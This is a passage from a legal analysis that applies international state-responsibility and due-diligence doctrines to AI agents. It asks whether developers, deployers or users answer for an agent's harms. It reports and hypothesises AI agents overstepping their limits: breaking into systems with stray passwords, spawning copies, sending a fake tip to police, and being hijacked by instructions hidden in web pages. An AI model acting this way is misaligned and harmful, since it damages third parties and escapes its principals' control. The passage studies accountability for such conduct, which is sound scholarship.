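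A clear ban on using other people's passwords wouldn't relieve the firm of responsibility either, because a sponsor answers even for acts that go against its instructions. This rule seems harsh on a careful deployer, but without it a firm could escape responsibility by writing "obey the law" in a system prompt and then giving the agent a command line. The *Tadić* judges were concerned about the same kind of evasion when they refused to let states shelter behind their orders.

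### One AI agent or a group?

All this depends on whether AI agents can form a group in the *Tadić* sense, and it is often unclear how many agents there are. Arbel and colleagues imagine a homeowner who lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a swarm of cheap open-source agents, with which the home assistant coordinates. Three months later the FBI calls, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which agent approved the connection. The original and its seventeen copies could count as one agent because they began identical, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory.

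*Tadić* avoids the counting problem because the judges looked for structure: a chain of command, a set of rules and outward symbols of authority. By analogy, a coordinating AI agent and the copies that take its orders would qualify as a group, however many there are. Two copies of one model that work for unrelated customers would not qualify, although they have the same dispositions, because neither commands the other and nobody commands both. An outside service that supplies data to the group would not belong to it unless it took orders from the coordinator.

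A single AI agent with one task looks like an individual, so the strict rule would apply to it. This leads to the odd result that the firm would answer for the break-in if it used twenty coordinated agents but might not if it used one, although the wholesaler suffers the same loss. The number of agents is often an engineering choice, and sometimes no person makes it. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents on its own. A job could therefore start with a single agent and become a group operation a minute later.

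Cassese's reasons for being stricter about individuals also apply poorly to AI agents. An AI agent has no liability of its own, so it has no motive to pass liability on to a government or a company. The *Tadić* judges thought control of a group extended to its members because members normally follow the group's rules. A lone AI agent is likewise built to follow its system prompt. The reasons for the looser test therefore apply to a single AI agent about as well as to a fleet, even though the wording of the test does not cover a single agent.

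The detective exception might close the gap, because an AI agent that breaks in while collecting prices has exceeded a lawful task, as the detective did, and has done so to complete it. But this exception makes whoever entrusted the task responsible, which could mean the furniture shop as much as the firm, even though the shop may not have known that the agent could log in anywhere. The International Law Commission takes the contrary view that whoever gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that they will be carried out unlawfully. That seems fairer for a user who asks for something lawful and controls none of the permissions.

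### Developers as shadow principals

The developer's position is harder to settle, because its influence continues after training. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, examines that influence through agency law, the domestic law under which a legal agent is authorised to act for a principal and the principal is often bound by what the legal agent does. Lee argues that the developer has a persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete, influence over the actions of an AI agent that appears to act for its user, and calls the developer a "shadow principal".

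According to Lee, agency law currently lacks adequate tools for dealing with such a party, whose presence undermines the law's aims in cases involving AI agents. Lee would keep the framework and adapt its existing tools.

Lee's account resembles overall control, though it isn't an argument for it. Both concern a party that shapes conduct in general without ordering the particular act. If Lee is right, a developer can't defend itself simply by claiming to be a manufacturer whose involvement ended when the product left the factory. But Lee identifies a gap in the law of legal agents, and it doesn't follow that the developer should answer for everything an AI agent does. *Tadić* requires the controlling party to have a role in organising, coordinating or planning a group's activity. A developer can greatly influence how its model behaves without organising anything a particular customer does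 with it.

The comparison is stronger when the developer's influence is "obscured". Cassese favours overall control partly because covert sponsors hide their instructions, and a user likewise has little way to tell whether an AI agent chose a supplier because of the user's request or because of something in its training. This is a good argument for making developers disclose more about how they steer their models. It is a weaker argument for attribution, since the hidden influence may have had nothing to do with the harm.

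### Must a developer answer for every copy?

The main objection to applying overall control to developers is the number of acts they would have to answer for. A state chooses the few groups it sponsors, while a developer supplies one model to millions of strangers. If shaping a model's general behaviour counted as organising, the developer would answer for every act of every copy, including frauds it had trained the model to refuse.

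*Tadić* does not go that far, because training and equipment are not enough by themselves. But the test would be easy to stretch. Cassese welcomes a 2007 decision in which the European Court of Human Rights attributed the conduct of international forces in Kosovo to the United Nations, on the ground that the UN had "ultimate authority and control". A developer that hosts its model could be said to have ultimate authority over everyone below it in the AI supply chain, since it sets the terms of use and can close any account.

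The developer could be held responsible only while it continues to shape the AI agents' behaviour after release, for instance by updating the model or running safety filters. This would at least exclude a developer that published its weights years ago and has no dealings with the people now running them. It would also fit the fact that influence comes from several sources. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, point to system prompts, tools and safety filters as well as the model's weights.

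But continuing influence is far too broad a test. A developer that hosts its model influences all its customers, including both hospitals and fraudsters. The test would have made Anthropic responsible for the GTG-1002 break-ins, and it would count safety filters as evidence of control.

It would be better to ask whether the developer organised the particular group of AI agents that did the harm. The GTG-1002 operators organised their campaign themselves, and Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent was closer to equipment. A developer that ran the price-collecting service itself and assigned the jobs to its own AI agents would be responsible as the deployer. A company that only develops the model would rarely be responsible under this test. That meets the objection about copies, but it also means that overall control does little for a victim whose complaint is about how the developer trained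 the model.

A dissent in *Bosnian Genocide* preferred a much narrower version of the test, according to a summary reproduced in the Institute for Research of Genocide Canada's *Canadian Parliament Adopts Srebrenica Genocide Resolution*. It would apply overall control where the state and the group share the aim of committing international crimes. A similar limit for companies would protect almost every developer from responsibility. It would also protect most deployers, because a firm that sells price data seldom wants a break-in. Victims would again bear the losses that nobody intended.

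The judges in *Tadić* wanted more compelling evidence of control when a state sponsors fighters outside its own territory, but thought control might be easier to establish when a neighbouring state uses them to pursue its own territorial ambitions. By analogy, a court could demand strong evidence before attributing the conduct of a customer's AI agent to a distant developer, and less when the developer was using that agent for its own ends. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platform providers and advertisers whose objectives an AI agent may reflect alongside its user's. If a developer secretly trains a shopping agent to favour its commercial partners, and the agent buys a worse product from one of them, the purchase serves the developer's own ends. The case for attributing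 that purchase to the developer is much stronger than the case for attributing a fraud that a stranger commits using the agent.

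## Treating the agent as part of whoever deploys it

The effective control and overall control tests both apply to outsiders and depend on how closely a state was involved with them. No such test is needed for a state's own soldiers, because what they do on duty is the state's act whether or not anyone ordered it. Some lawyers think an autonomous system should be treated like the soldiers. If the same goes for companies, a firm that installs an AI agent, gives it passwords and sets it to work has added to its own staff or equipment. The market-research firm in the invented case would then have broken into the wholesaler's system, just as if one of its clerks had done it. A court would not need to ask who ordered the break-in, or why twenty AI agents form a group and one does not.

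### Organs and complete dependence

Under Article 4, a state answers for its organs. The International Law Commission used the word broadly, to cover courts and legislatures as well as ministries and armies. A state cannot avoid responsibility by leaving a body off its official list of organs, because international law also treats any body as an organ if it depends on the state so completely that it is merely the state's instrument.

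The International Court of Justice developed this idea of complete dependence in *Nicaragua*. James Crawford, the Commission's former rapporteur, drew four factors from the judgment, which Samuli Haataja sets out in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021):

- whether the state created the group;
- whether the state's involvement went beyond training and money;
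- whether the state in fact exercised complete control, as opposed to some control or a potential for it;
- whether the state selected, installed or paid the group's political leaders.

Militias rarely pass. The Court decided that neither the contras nor, in 2007, the Bosnian Serb army had depended completely on its sponsor.

An AI agent looks like a much better candidate, since it does nothing without somebody's computing power, passwords and tasks. But the factors, applied by analogy to a private supply chain, do not all point to the same company. The developer created the model, while the deployer built the agent around it and wrote the system prompt, which is roughly the software equivalent of political leadership. The deployer and the user exercise most of the actual control, while a developer that hosts the model mainly has potential control, because it can cut off access. The deployer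 has the strongest connection overall, but it is not as exclusive as a state's connection with its army.

### The argument for states

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that lawyers rely on Article 8 too readily. Article 8 covers actors who are not organs of the state, and it requires meeting the demanding *Nicaragua* test. A military cyber command is an organ of the state, so if it fields an autonomous system, attribution does not depend on who or what carried out the operation. Relying on Article 8 only makes the case harder to prove.

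Boutin also relies on Article 4. But attribution requires a human act, so Boutin disagrees with writers who think Article 4 makes it straightforward. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Malik and colleagues, like Boutin, trace responsibility to the decision to use the system.

Pacholska, in *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction*, tests this with an imaginary automated weapon that guards a military base against approaching people and incoming objects. Villagers carrying machetes for protection flee towards the base at night, and the system mistakes them for attackers. In one version, the commander checks with human sentries, who make the same mistake, and then approves the shot. If the mistake was honest and reasonable and the commander took every feasible precaution, Pacholska thinks there was arguably no breach of the laws of war. The state then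 escapes responsibility, for reasons unrelated to AI. In the other version, a fully autonomous system fires by itself. Existing law can deal with that too, because the commander's decision to use such a system was wrongful and the commander is an organ of the state.

Pacholska considers a weapon that passed its legal review, was too complex for its users to understand, and malfunctioned in conditions much like those of its tests. It seems unfair to send the commander before a military court so that the state can be held responsible, so Pacholska proposes treating such a weapon as a legal agent of the state. The International Court of Justice once described a legal agent of the United Nations as any person through whom it acts, and Pacholska would extend that description to objects. Pacholska acknowledges that this would change the law. The proposal is also attractive when applied to companies,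 because a victim could hold the firm responsible without first finding an employee to blame.

Haataja mostly treats autonomous software as a tool, but also considers a state that gives its software legal personality to try to avoid responsibility for what the software does. This would fail because responsibility under international law depends on the real connection between the state and the software. Software that depends completely on the state would count as a state organ, whatever domestic law called it.

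The weak point in Haataja's analysis is the claim that software cannot act contrary to its instructions because it can do only what its programming allows. Haataja's example is Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest between automatic hacking systems. Mayhem chose its own strategy and often surprised its developers, but it was pursuing a goal they had set, with techniques they had given it. An AI agent built on a trained model can disregard a plain sentence in its system prompt, and it makes little sense to say that it is following instructions when it does.

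### Does an organ have to be human?

The main legal objection is still that the Articles assume the actors are human. Haataja answers that an "entity" in Article 4 can be almost anything with a separate existence. On the Commission's narrower reading, Haataja's hypothetical software would qualify as an entity only because the state had made it a legal person. An ordinary AI agent, on that reading, is something an organ uses.

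Whether the system's conduct is itself attributed to the state often makes no difference, since some official decided to use the system and that decision is the state's act. It could matter when the decision was reasonable. Suppose officials tested a system properly and deployed it for a suitable purpose, but it still did harm. If only the officials' conduct counts, there may be nothing wrongful. If the system's conduct also counts as the state's, the state can be responsible even though none of its people made a mistake, at least where the rule it broke does not depend on intent or carelessness. Anyone who applies this idea to companies faces the same choice, and only attributing the system's conduct directly to the company gives people harmed by a careful deployer anything beyond a claim for carelessness.

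### Acts beyond authority

This position is attractive because of Article 7, under which a state still answers for an organ that disobeys orders on duty. In the early twentieth century, Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman who ran a boarding house in Mexico City. They later took him to their barracks and killed him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because, even if the soldiers had been disobeying orders, they had worn their uniforms and used their barracks, and so had appeared to act for the state.

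By analogy, a ban in the system prompt would not let the market-research firm avoid responsibility under this test, just as it would not under the overall control test. The AI agent was doing the firm's work and had logged in from the firm's servers, which are the closest equivalents to a soldier's uniform and barracks.

Article 7 does not cover purely private acts. The *Tallinn Manual* gives the example of someone who uses access to a state's computer systems to commit crimes for personal gain. AI agents have no families or businesses of their own to benefit, so this exception would seldom help a deployer. It would most plausibly apply when an outsider hijacks an agent, for instance by planting hidden instructions on a web page that the agent reads. The agent then serves the outsider, somewhat like a bribed official. But it still has the deployer's passwords and acts under the deployer's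 name, so a victim could reasonably argue that it appeared to be acting for the deployer.

### Employees and contracts

Domestic law has a rule similar to Article 7. Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer took care and had forbidden the act. The UK Supreme Court applied that limit in 2020, when it held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had put the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company and was not doing its business.

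An AI agent that breaks into a system to get the prices it was told to collect is overdoing its job, so the victim could still hold the deployer liable. An agent that copied itself to a stranger's server for no purpose connected with any task would be harder to classify. But the law can release employers from liability for acts unconnected with the job partly because the employee remains liable. If the deployer of an AI agent could use the same limit, the victim might have nobody to sue.

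Vicarious liability also has a version of the human-act problem. It normally makes an employer liable for a wrong committed by an employee, but software owes no legal duties, so it cannot commit a wrong. A court would have to take the small but new step of asking whether the act would have been wrongful if a person had done it.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, doubt that AI agents are similar enough to employees for regulators to rely on the comparison. They regard AI agents as less predictable, because an agent imitates causal reasoning, may tolerate risks that its user would not, and cannot reliably explain why it did something. This makes supervision harder, but it doesn't show that the victim should bear the loss, since the victim is even less able to supervise the agent than the deployer is.

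Contract law has gone further. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) prepares model statutes that countries may enact. Article 7 of its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) lets the parties to a contract agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, the article attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A party cannot escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. If a shop's purchasing agent orders 4,000 chairs when the shop wanted 40, the order is still attributed to the shop.

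However, Reed and colleagues mention in a note that the user is not responsible if the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A supplier who had sold the shop 40 chairs every spring might have to check with the shop before delivering 4,000.

The rule is the clearest published example of attributing an automated system's acts to its user, but it works because a contract has known parties who chose to deal with each other. The wholesaler never agreed to deal with anyone's AI agent. It may also be hard to identify "the person who uses the system" when a shop uses a service that a research firm operates.

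### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule was enacted as AB 316 and is section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

In the best-known attempt at this excuse, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2022 the chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written while the bill was before the legislature, describes the case and says there were no examples of a defendant using the argument successfully, so the bill was a precaution.

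Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as banning all evidence about the AI, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or somebody else's fault. The final text addresses this concern by allowing defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or company. The Committee pointed out that plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case.

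Maggy Krell, the Assembly member who wrote AB 316, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The bill is simple, but it does less than Article 4 would if it applied. It only stops the deployer from blaming the AI agent, and does not make the agent's act the deployer's own.

Suppose the wholesaler sued all three companies in California. Under AB 316, none of them could use the defence that the AI agent did it by itself. The developer could still argue that the firm gave the agent reckless permissions, the firm that the model had a hidden tendency to misuse passwords, and the shop that it had only asked for prices. AB 316 does not specify which of them should pay or how to divide the damages. Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, says it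 also leaves unclear which company may not use the defence, but the words "developed, modified, or used" seem to cover all three.

International law still allows a narrow version of that excuse. According to Pacholska, a simple mechanical malfunction of a weapon usually counts as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control that excuses what would otherwise be a breach. A state cannot use this excuse if it helped cause the situation or had accepted the risk. An AI agent that completes its task in an unwelcome way has not broken down like a jammed gun, and anyone who deploys an agent knows that it will choose its own methods. A deployer should therefore rarely be excused on this ground, even under rules borrowed from international law.

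### Executive Order 14409

American federal policy treats AI agents as tools of the people who use them. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing criminal laws, including those on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud, against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Such use includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" for later criminal use.

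"Employing" here means using, and the order does not liken an AI agent to an employee whose unauthorised acts are also the employer's. It creates no new offence, gives victims no right to sue, and does not change the intent that existing crimes require. It is aimed at people like the GTG-1002 operators, who picked their targets, and does little about an AI agent that breaks in when nobody wanted it to.

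### Approval after the act

A company can also take on responsibility after the agent has acted. Under Article 11, a state is responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own, as Iran did when its authorities approved and prolonged the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran.

A state must meet both parts of the test, so praise or support is not enough. Haataja cites the legal scholars Nicholas Tsagourias and Michael Farrell, who argue that adoption must be clear, explicit and from the highest levels of government. In their view, American officials' acknowledgement in the press that the United States was behind Stuxnet would not have been enough. Actions can also amount to adoption. In the *Tallinn Manual*'s example, a state deliberately uses its own cyber forces to shield a group of hackers so that their operation can continue as the state's own. A state may also adopt some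 of a group's operations and not others.

The private-law parallel is ratification, in which a principal approves a legal agent's unauthorized act and is then bound by it. Ratification is easier to establish than adoption under Article 11. Courts can infer it from conduct, typically when the principal learns the facts and keeps the benefit. But it is less flexible, because a principal generally has to accept or reject a transaction as a whole.

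If the market-research firm discovers how its AI agent got the prices and sells them to the furniture shop anyway, it has ratified the break-in, or done something very close to it. If the firm also leaves the agent logged in to collect next week's prices, the comparison with the Tehran case is a good one. The shop has ratified nothing if it receives a spreadsheet and doesn't know where the figures came from.

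Publishing an account of what went wrong should not count as adoption, because it acknowledges the conduct without approving it. A rule that treated acknowledgement as approval would punish companies for disclosing incidents. The larger limitation of Article 11 is that it adds responsibility only for those who decide to profit from the harm, since a company that switches the AI agent off and apologises has not adopted the agent's conduct.

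### Which company is the state?

Treating an AI agent as part of its deployer settles the case that the effective control test could not. The firm is responsible for the break-in even though nobody ordered it. It remains responsible whether its instructions were vague or were strict and the agent ignored them.

Applying state-responsibility tests to AI is difficult because a state is a single legal person and an AI supply chain includes several. Courts have faced a simple form of this problem with borrowed workers. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver, who negligently injured somebody. The House of Lords held the authority liable because the hirers could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. By the same reasoning, the firm that controlled the passwords and tools would be liable for the break-in, and the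 furniture shop, which could say only what to fetch, would not. The case helps less in deciding between the firm and the developer, since each decided part of how the AI agent works.

A longer chain of AI agents makes it harder to identify a deployer. Srinivasan describes one company's coordinating agent handing a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third's. No person chose that combination, and a deployer may not know which agents were working on its behalf. The agents further down also have their own deployers, who gave them their tools and perhaps charged for the work. This complicates the argument that whoever deployed the coordinator answers for everything downstream, as a state answers for an organ however many subordinates it uses.

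The supplier can also remain answerable for what the AI agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California in 2024 allowed a claim that a company selling AI to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' legal agent. The legal agent in that claim is the supplier, which can be sued and can pay. This approach keeps the supplier in the case as a second defendant, whereas treating the AI agent as part of the deployer tends to remove the supplier.

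The other objection is that this approach is unfair to deployers. A state recruits, trains and disciplines its own soldiers, which is much of the reason it must answer for them when they disobey, but a deployer usually buys a model that someone else trained. Reed and colleagues observe that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, who know more about how their models fail. Putting the whole burden on any one party makes it liable for things it could neither know about nor control.

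The deployer can address some of these problems by choosing another supplier, narrowing the agent's permissions or buying insurance, and a victim benefits considerably from having one obvious company to sue. But Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for deployers an open legal question, and warn that it would discourage the use of AI agents unless companies had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. A two-person firm may be unable to afford insurance or negotiate terms with a large developer. If the model has a defect that the firm could not have found through reasonable testing, the firm pays the wholesaler first. It then has to recover the money from the developer, either under a contract that the developer probably wrote or through product liability law.

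## Due diligence: responsibility for failing to prevent the harm

Under the doctrine of due diligence, responsibility depends on fault. A court asks whether each party took reasonable steps to prevent the break-in, and does not need to decide whose act it was. Each party answers only for its own failure, so the developer, the deployer and the user may all be responsible for the same harm, or none of them may be. If responsibility depended on whose act the break-in was, a deployer could have to pay for a defect it could not have found, while the developer that missed the defect might pay nothing.

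Due diligence suits AI agents because it applies even when nobody ordered the harm. It also avoids the dispute over whether responsibility requires a human act, since somebody at the market-research firm in the hypothetical case left the AI agent free to use any password it found.

### How judges developed the duty

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible anyway, because it must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The Court held that every state has a duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

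It was hard to prove what Albania knew. The Court refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines just because it controlled the waters. But that control made it difficult for Britain to collect evidence there, so the Court let Britain rely on inference. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and naval experts concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines so near the shore.

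Other cases concern harm that nobody intended. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged land across the border in Washington State, and in *Trail Smelter* (1941) a tribunal held that Canada had a duty to protect its neighbour from such damage. The "no-harm" principle grew out of this case. As *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) describes it, a state must do its best to minimise the risk of significant harm abroad, even when the activity causing it is lawful.

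The International Court of Justice discussed a state's capacity to act most fully in *Bosnian Genocide* (2007). It did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, but held that Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent genocide. That duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it, and how much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. Serbia had such influence through its close links with the Bosnian Serbs, but had not shown that it did anything to prevent the massacre. It could not excuse itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded.

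However, the Court awarded no compensation for this breach, because Bosnia had not shown that the massacre would have been averted if Serbia had tried to prevent it.

Deep-sea mining, in which states sponsor private companies doing risky and unfamiliar work, is a closer parallel to the AI industry. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's advisory opinion *Responsibilities and obligations of States sponsoring persons and entities* (2011) concludes that sponsoring states must pass and enforce laws, and that a contract with the company is not a substitute. States do not have to guarantee that the company never causes damage. The judges called due diligence a variable concept, because riskier activities demand more care and precautions once sufficient can become inadequate as scientific or technical knowledge improves.

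In 2025 the International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to climate change in another advisory opinion. It called the standard of diligence stringent because the threat is serious, and said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. Each state answers for its own conduct, and it cannot escape responsibility merely because many others contributed to the same damage.

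### Knowledge and capacity

None of these cases binds a private company. If a court or legislature applied the doctrine to an AI supply chain, it would have to ask what each party knew or should have known, what that party could have done, whether it took reasonable measures, and whether the kind of harm the duty is meant to prevent occurred.

The duty could require knowledge of a specific danger, as it did for Albania, which had to know about a particular minefield, or only of a serious risk, as it did for Serbia. The looser requirement makes more sense for AI agents, because a harmful run may be over in minutes and a duty that began only when somebody noticed the harm would usually begin too late.

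By late 2026 the general risk was hard to miss. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), argues that only the first company whose agents broke into someone else's systems could claim not to have known that this was possible. After a second or third incident, that excuse is gone. Kajunju was discussing the federal hacking statute, where the argument is weaker because prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A company may know that AI agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that one is breaking into this wholesaler's computer today. But that general knowledge is enough to create a duty to test the agent and restrict its permissions.

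Each party also knows different things. A developer that hosts its model can see patterns across many customers, the deployer knows which tools it gave the agent, and the user knows what they asked for. A small deployer might never hear that the same model misused passwords at another company. Law professor Paul Ohm told senators that no current law requires AI companies to report when somebody hacks or exploits their most advanced models, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer that keeps such incidents to itself increases its own share of the fault, because it knows of a danger that its customers do not.

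The power to switch off an AI agent is a poor test of attribution but a much better basis for a duty to prevent harm, because that duty depends on capacity. Similarly, Belgrade's links to the killers were not enough to prove that it controlled them, but they were enough to prove that it could have influenced them.

A data centre operator can cut the power, but it usually does not know what its customers' software is doing, so its ability to intervene creates little responsibility until somebody alerts it. A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer stop a run. But it had complete control over whether to publish them, and a court applying due diligence could examine that decision, so giving up control would not by itself let the developer escape responsibility.

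### What each party could reasonably do

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* recommends testing AI agents before and after deployment, detecting their failures, limiting what they can do and having people oversee high-stakes decisions. It addresses these recommendations to governments and companies in general, so applying them to the price-collecting case requires dividing them among the parties.

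The developer could have tested how the model behaves when a login page blocks its task, and trained it to stop and ask. If the tests showed that the model still used stray passwords one time in a hundred, the developer could have warned its customers or delayed the release. A developer that hosts the model can also look for signs of intrusion and suspend an account. Publishing the weights makes the earlier steps more important because, as 葉 notes, people who run an open model on their own hardware can remove its safety restrictions.

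The deployer can take the cheapest precautions. The market-research firm could have given the agent a short list of passwords and blocked all others, limited the number of queries per minute, and required a person's approval for any new login. Even after the break-in, an alarm to someone on duty might have saved the wholesaler most of the day it lost. The firm also needs to know which agents it is running. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from September 2026, is meant to ensure that businesses can see dangerous AI agents inside their own networks and stop them (Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

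It is reasonable to expect much less of the user. The furniture shop could have checked whether the prices it wanted were public, and told the firm if it knew they were not. It could not test the model or inspect its permissions. But if the AI agent had mentioned in a progress report that it had found a login, and the shop had replied "great, carry on", the shop would have known about the danger and had a chance to stop it.

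These duties overlap, so one precaution can prevent the harm when another fails. The firm's password block would have prevented the break-in even if the developer had tested nothing. But the developer knows that some of its customers will be careless, so it cannot leave everything to the firm.

### What counts as harm

Between states, the duty of due diligence does not cover trivial harm. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page from the NATO-accredited research centre behind the *Tallinn Manual*, collects governments' positions on cyber operations. Denmark requires significant harm, beyond inconvenience or minor disruption, and the Czech Republic requires serious adverse consequences, which need not be physical. A one-day failure of a wholesaler's ordering system would probably be too minor to meet these thresholds, but the same failure at a hospital might be serious enough.

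Private law has little reason to copy that threshold. States tolerate small injuries partly to avoid constant disputes, whereas courts deal with modest claims between companies every day. The requirement that harm actually occur carries over more naturally. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the court held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide is committed. Similarly, a company sued for carelessness normally has to pay only if somebody suffered damage. A reckless deployer whose AI agents do no damage therefore escapes responsibility, unless a regulator can act before any damage occurs.

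### A duty, or another way to attribute the act?

States disagree on whether the *Corfu Channel* duty binds them online. Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have treated it as a voluntary norm, according to CCDCOE, while a growing number of others, including France, Germany and Japan, regard it as binding.

Scholars disagree about what kind of rule due diligence is. International lawyers distinguish *primary rules*, which set out what states must do, from *secondary rules*, which determine when a state is responsible for breaking a primary rule and what the consequences are. Attribution belongs to the secondary rules, but lawyers usually treat due diligence as part of particular primary rules, such as the duties to prevent pollution or genocide.

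Chircop (2018), in *A Due Diligence Standard of Attribution in Cyberspace*, proposes using due diligence as a test for attribution, because it is so hard to prove who was behind a cyber operation that the ordinary rules of attribution cannot work properly. Under this standard, a state that failed to exercise due diligence over an operation would answer for the operation itself.

If companies faced the same rule, a careless deployer would be treated as having committed the break-in. The wholesaler could then rely on any law that the break-in violated, without needing a separate rule requiring care. But attribution would still not establish the intent that hacking laws require, and it would treat a firm that forgot to set a permission like one that sent its AI agent to steal. The older cases distinguished between failing to prevent a harm and causing it. Albania was responsible for failing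 to warn ships, not for laying the mines. If carelessness had been enough for attribution, Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica would have made it responsible for committing it. Chircop limits the proposal to cyberspace, where proof is unusually difficult, but a company running an AI agent can keep complete logs. Requiring those logs would be a better response to the difficulty of proof than treating every careless company as a hacker.

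Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, would apply due diligence beyond cyberspace. The International Law Commission considered due diligence while preparing the Articles on State Responsibility but left it out, although it built several other Articles by generalising from primary rules. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that lawyers could generalise due diligence in the same way and so develop the law on when states are responsible in connection with non-state actors. The equivalent for AI would be a single general standard of care over AI agents, which would apply whether an agent broke into a computer, libelled somebody or leaked medical records. A legislature could write that standard in a paragraph, but it would be a large change because private law now has different rules for each of those wrongs.

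Coco and de Souza Dias think the debate about labels has distracted lawyers from existing duties. They describe a patchwork of separate obligations to prevent, stop or redress harm, each with its own conditions, and treat due diligence as the standard of conduct within them. On their account, the *Corfu Channel* duty seems limited to third parties' acts, while the no-harm principle also covers damage the state itself causes.

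A developer whose customer uses the model for fraud is in something like Albania's position, since somebody else is using what it controls to do harm. A deployer whose own AI agent goes wrong is more like the owner of the smelter. It is running a risky activity for its own benefit, so it has less excuse for not monitoring what the agent does.

Describing the law as a patchwork of separate duties is the most accurate account, but it is the least helpful to victims, who have to find a duty that covers their particular loss. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. A statute about computer intrusion might not help someone wrongly accused in such a tip.

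### What states owe for private AI agents

Due diligence may apply in its original form, as a duty a state owes to other states, when private companies on its territory develop or run AI agents. According to Just Security, international law "arguably" requires such a state to try to prevent or mitigate harm abroad, whether an agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that its models had accessed Australian government systems. Johnson cites the incident as a sign that such break-ins are becoming routine. The United States did not order the access, and nobody suggests that OpenAI is one of its organs. Australia could still ask whether American authorities had done enough to prevent it.

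Read strictly, Australia's published position would rarely cover the conduct of private companies, because it refers to stopping an "internationally wrongful act", which means a breach of international law, and private companies rarely commit those. The Czech position expressly covers private individuals who violate another state's rights, and Austria's covers any cyber activity contrary to those rights. This broader wording is closer to *Corfu Channel*, in which the Court never established that a state had laid the mines.

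A state does not have to watch every AI agent on its territory. Austria, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic reject a duty of constant monitoring. But Austria expects a state to maintain a minimum of technical infrastructure and capacity, and to take reasonable measures once it knows, or should know, of a harmful operation. Those measures should at least include telling the injured state.

The seabed opinion suggests that a government also needs laws it can enforce, and cannot rely entirely on companies' promises. On 9 October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, Stanciuc reports. That is a start, but companies can ignore an instruction more easily than a statute. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and would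 let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). The bill would also require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

These duties would not help the wholesaler much directly, because a private company generally cannot sue a foreign state for breaking the *Corfu Channel* duty. The wholesaler's own government would have to take up the complaint. The duties are useful mainly because they give a government a reason to regulate its AI companies before another government complains.

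### How this differs from negligence

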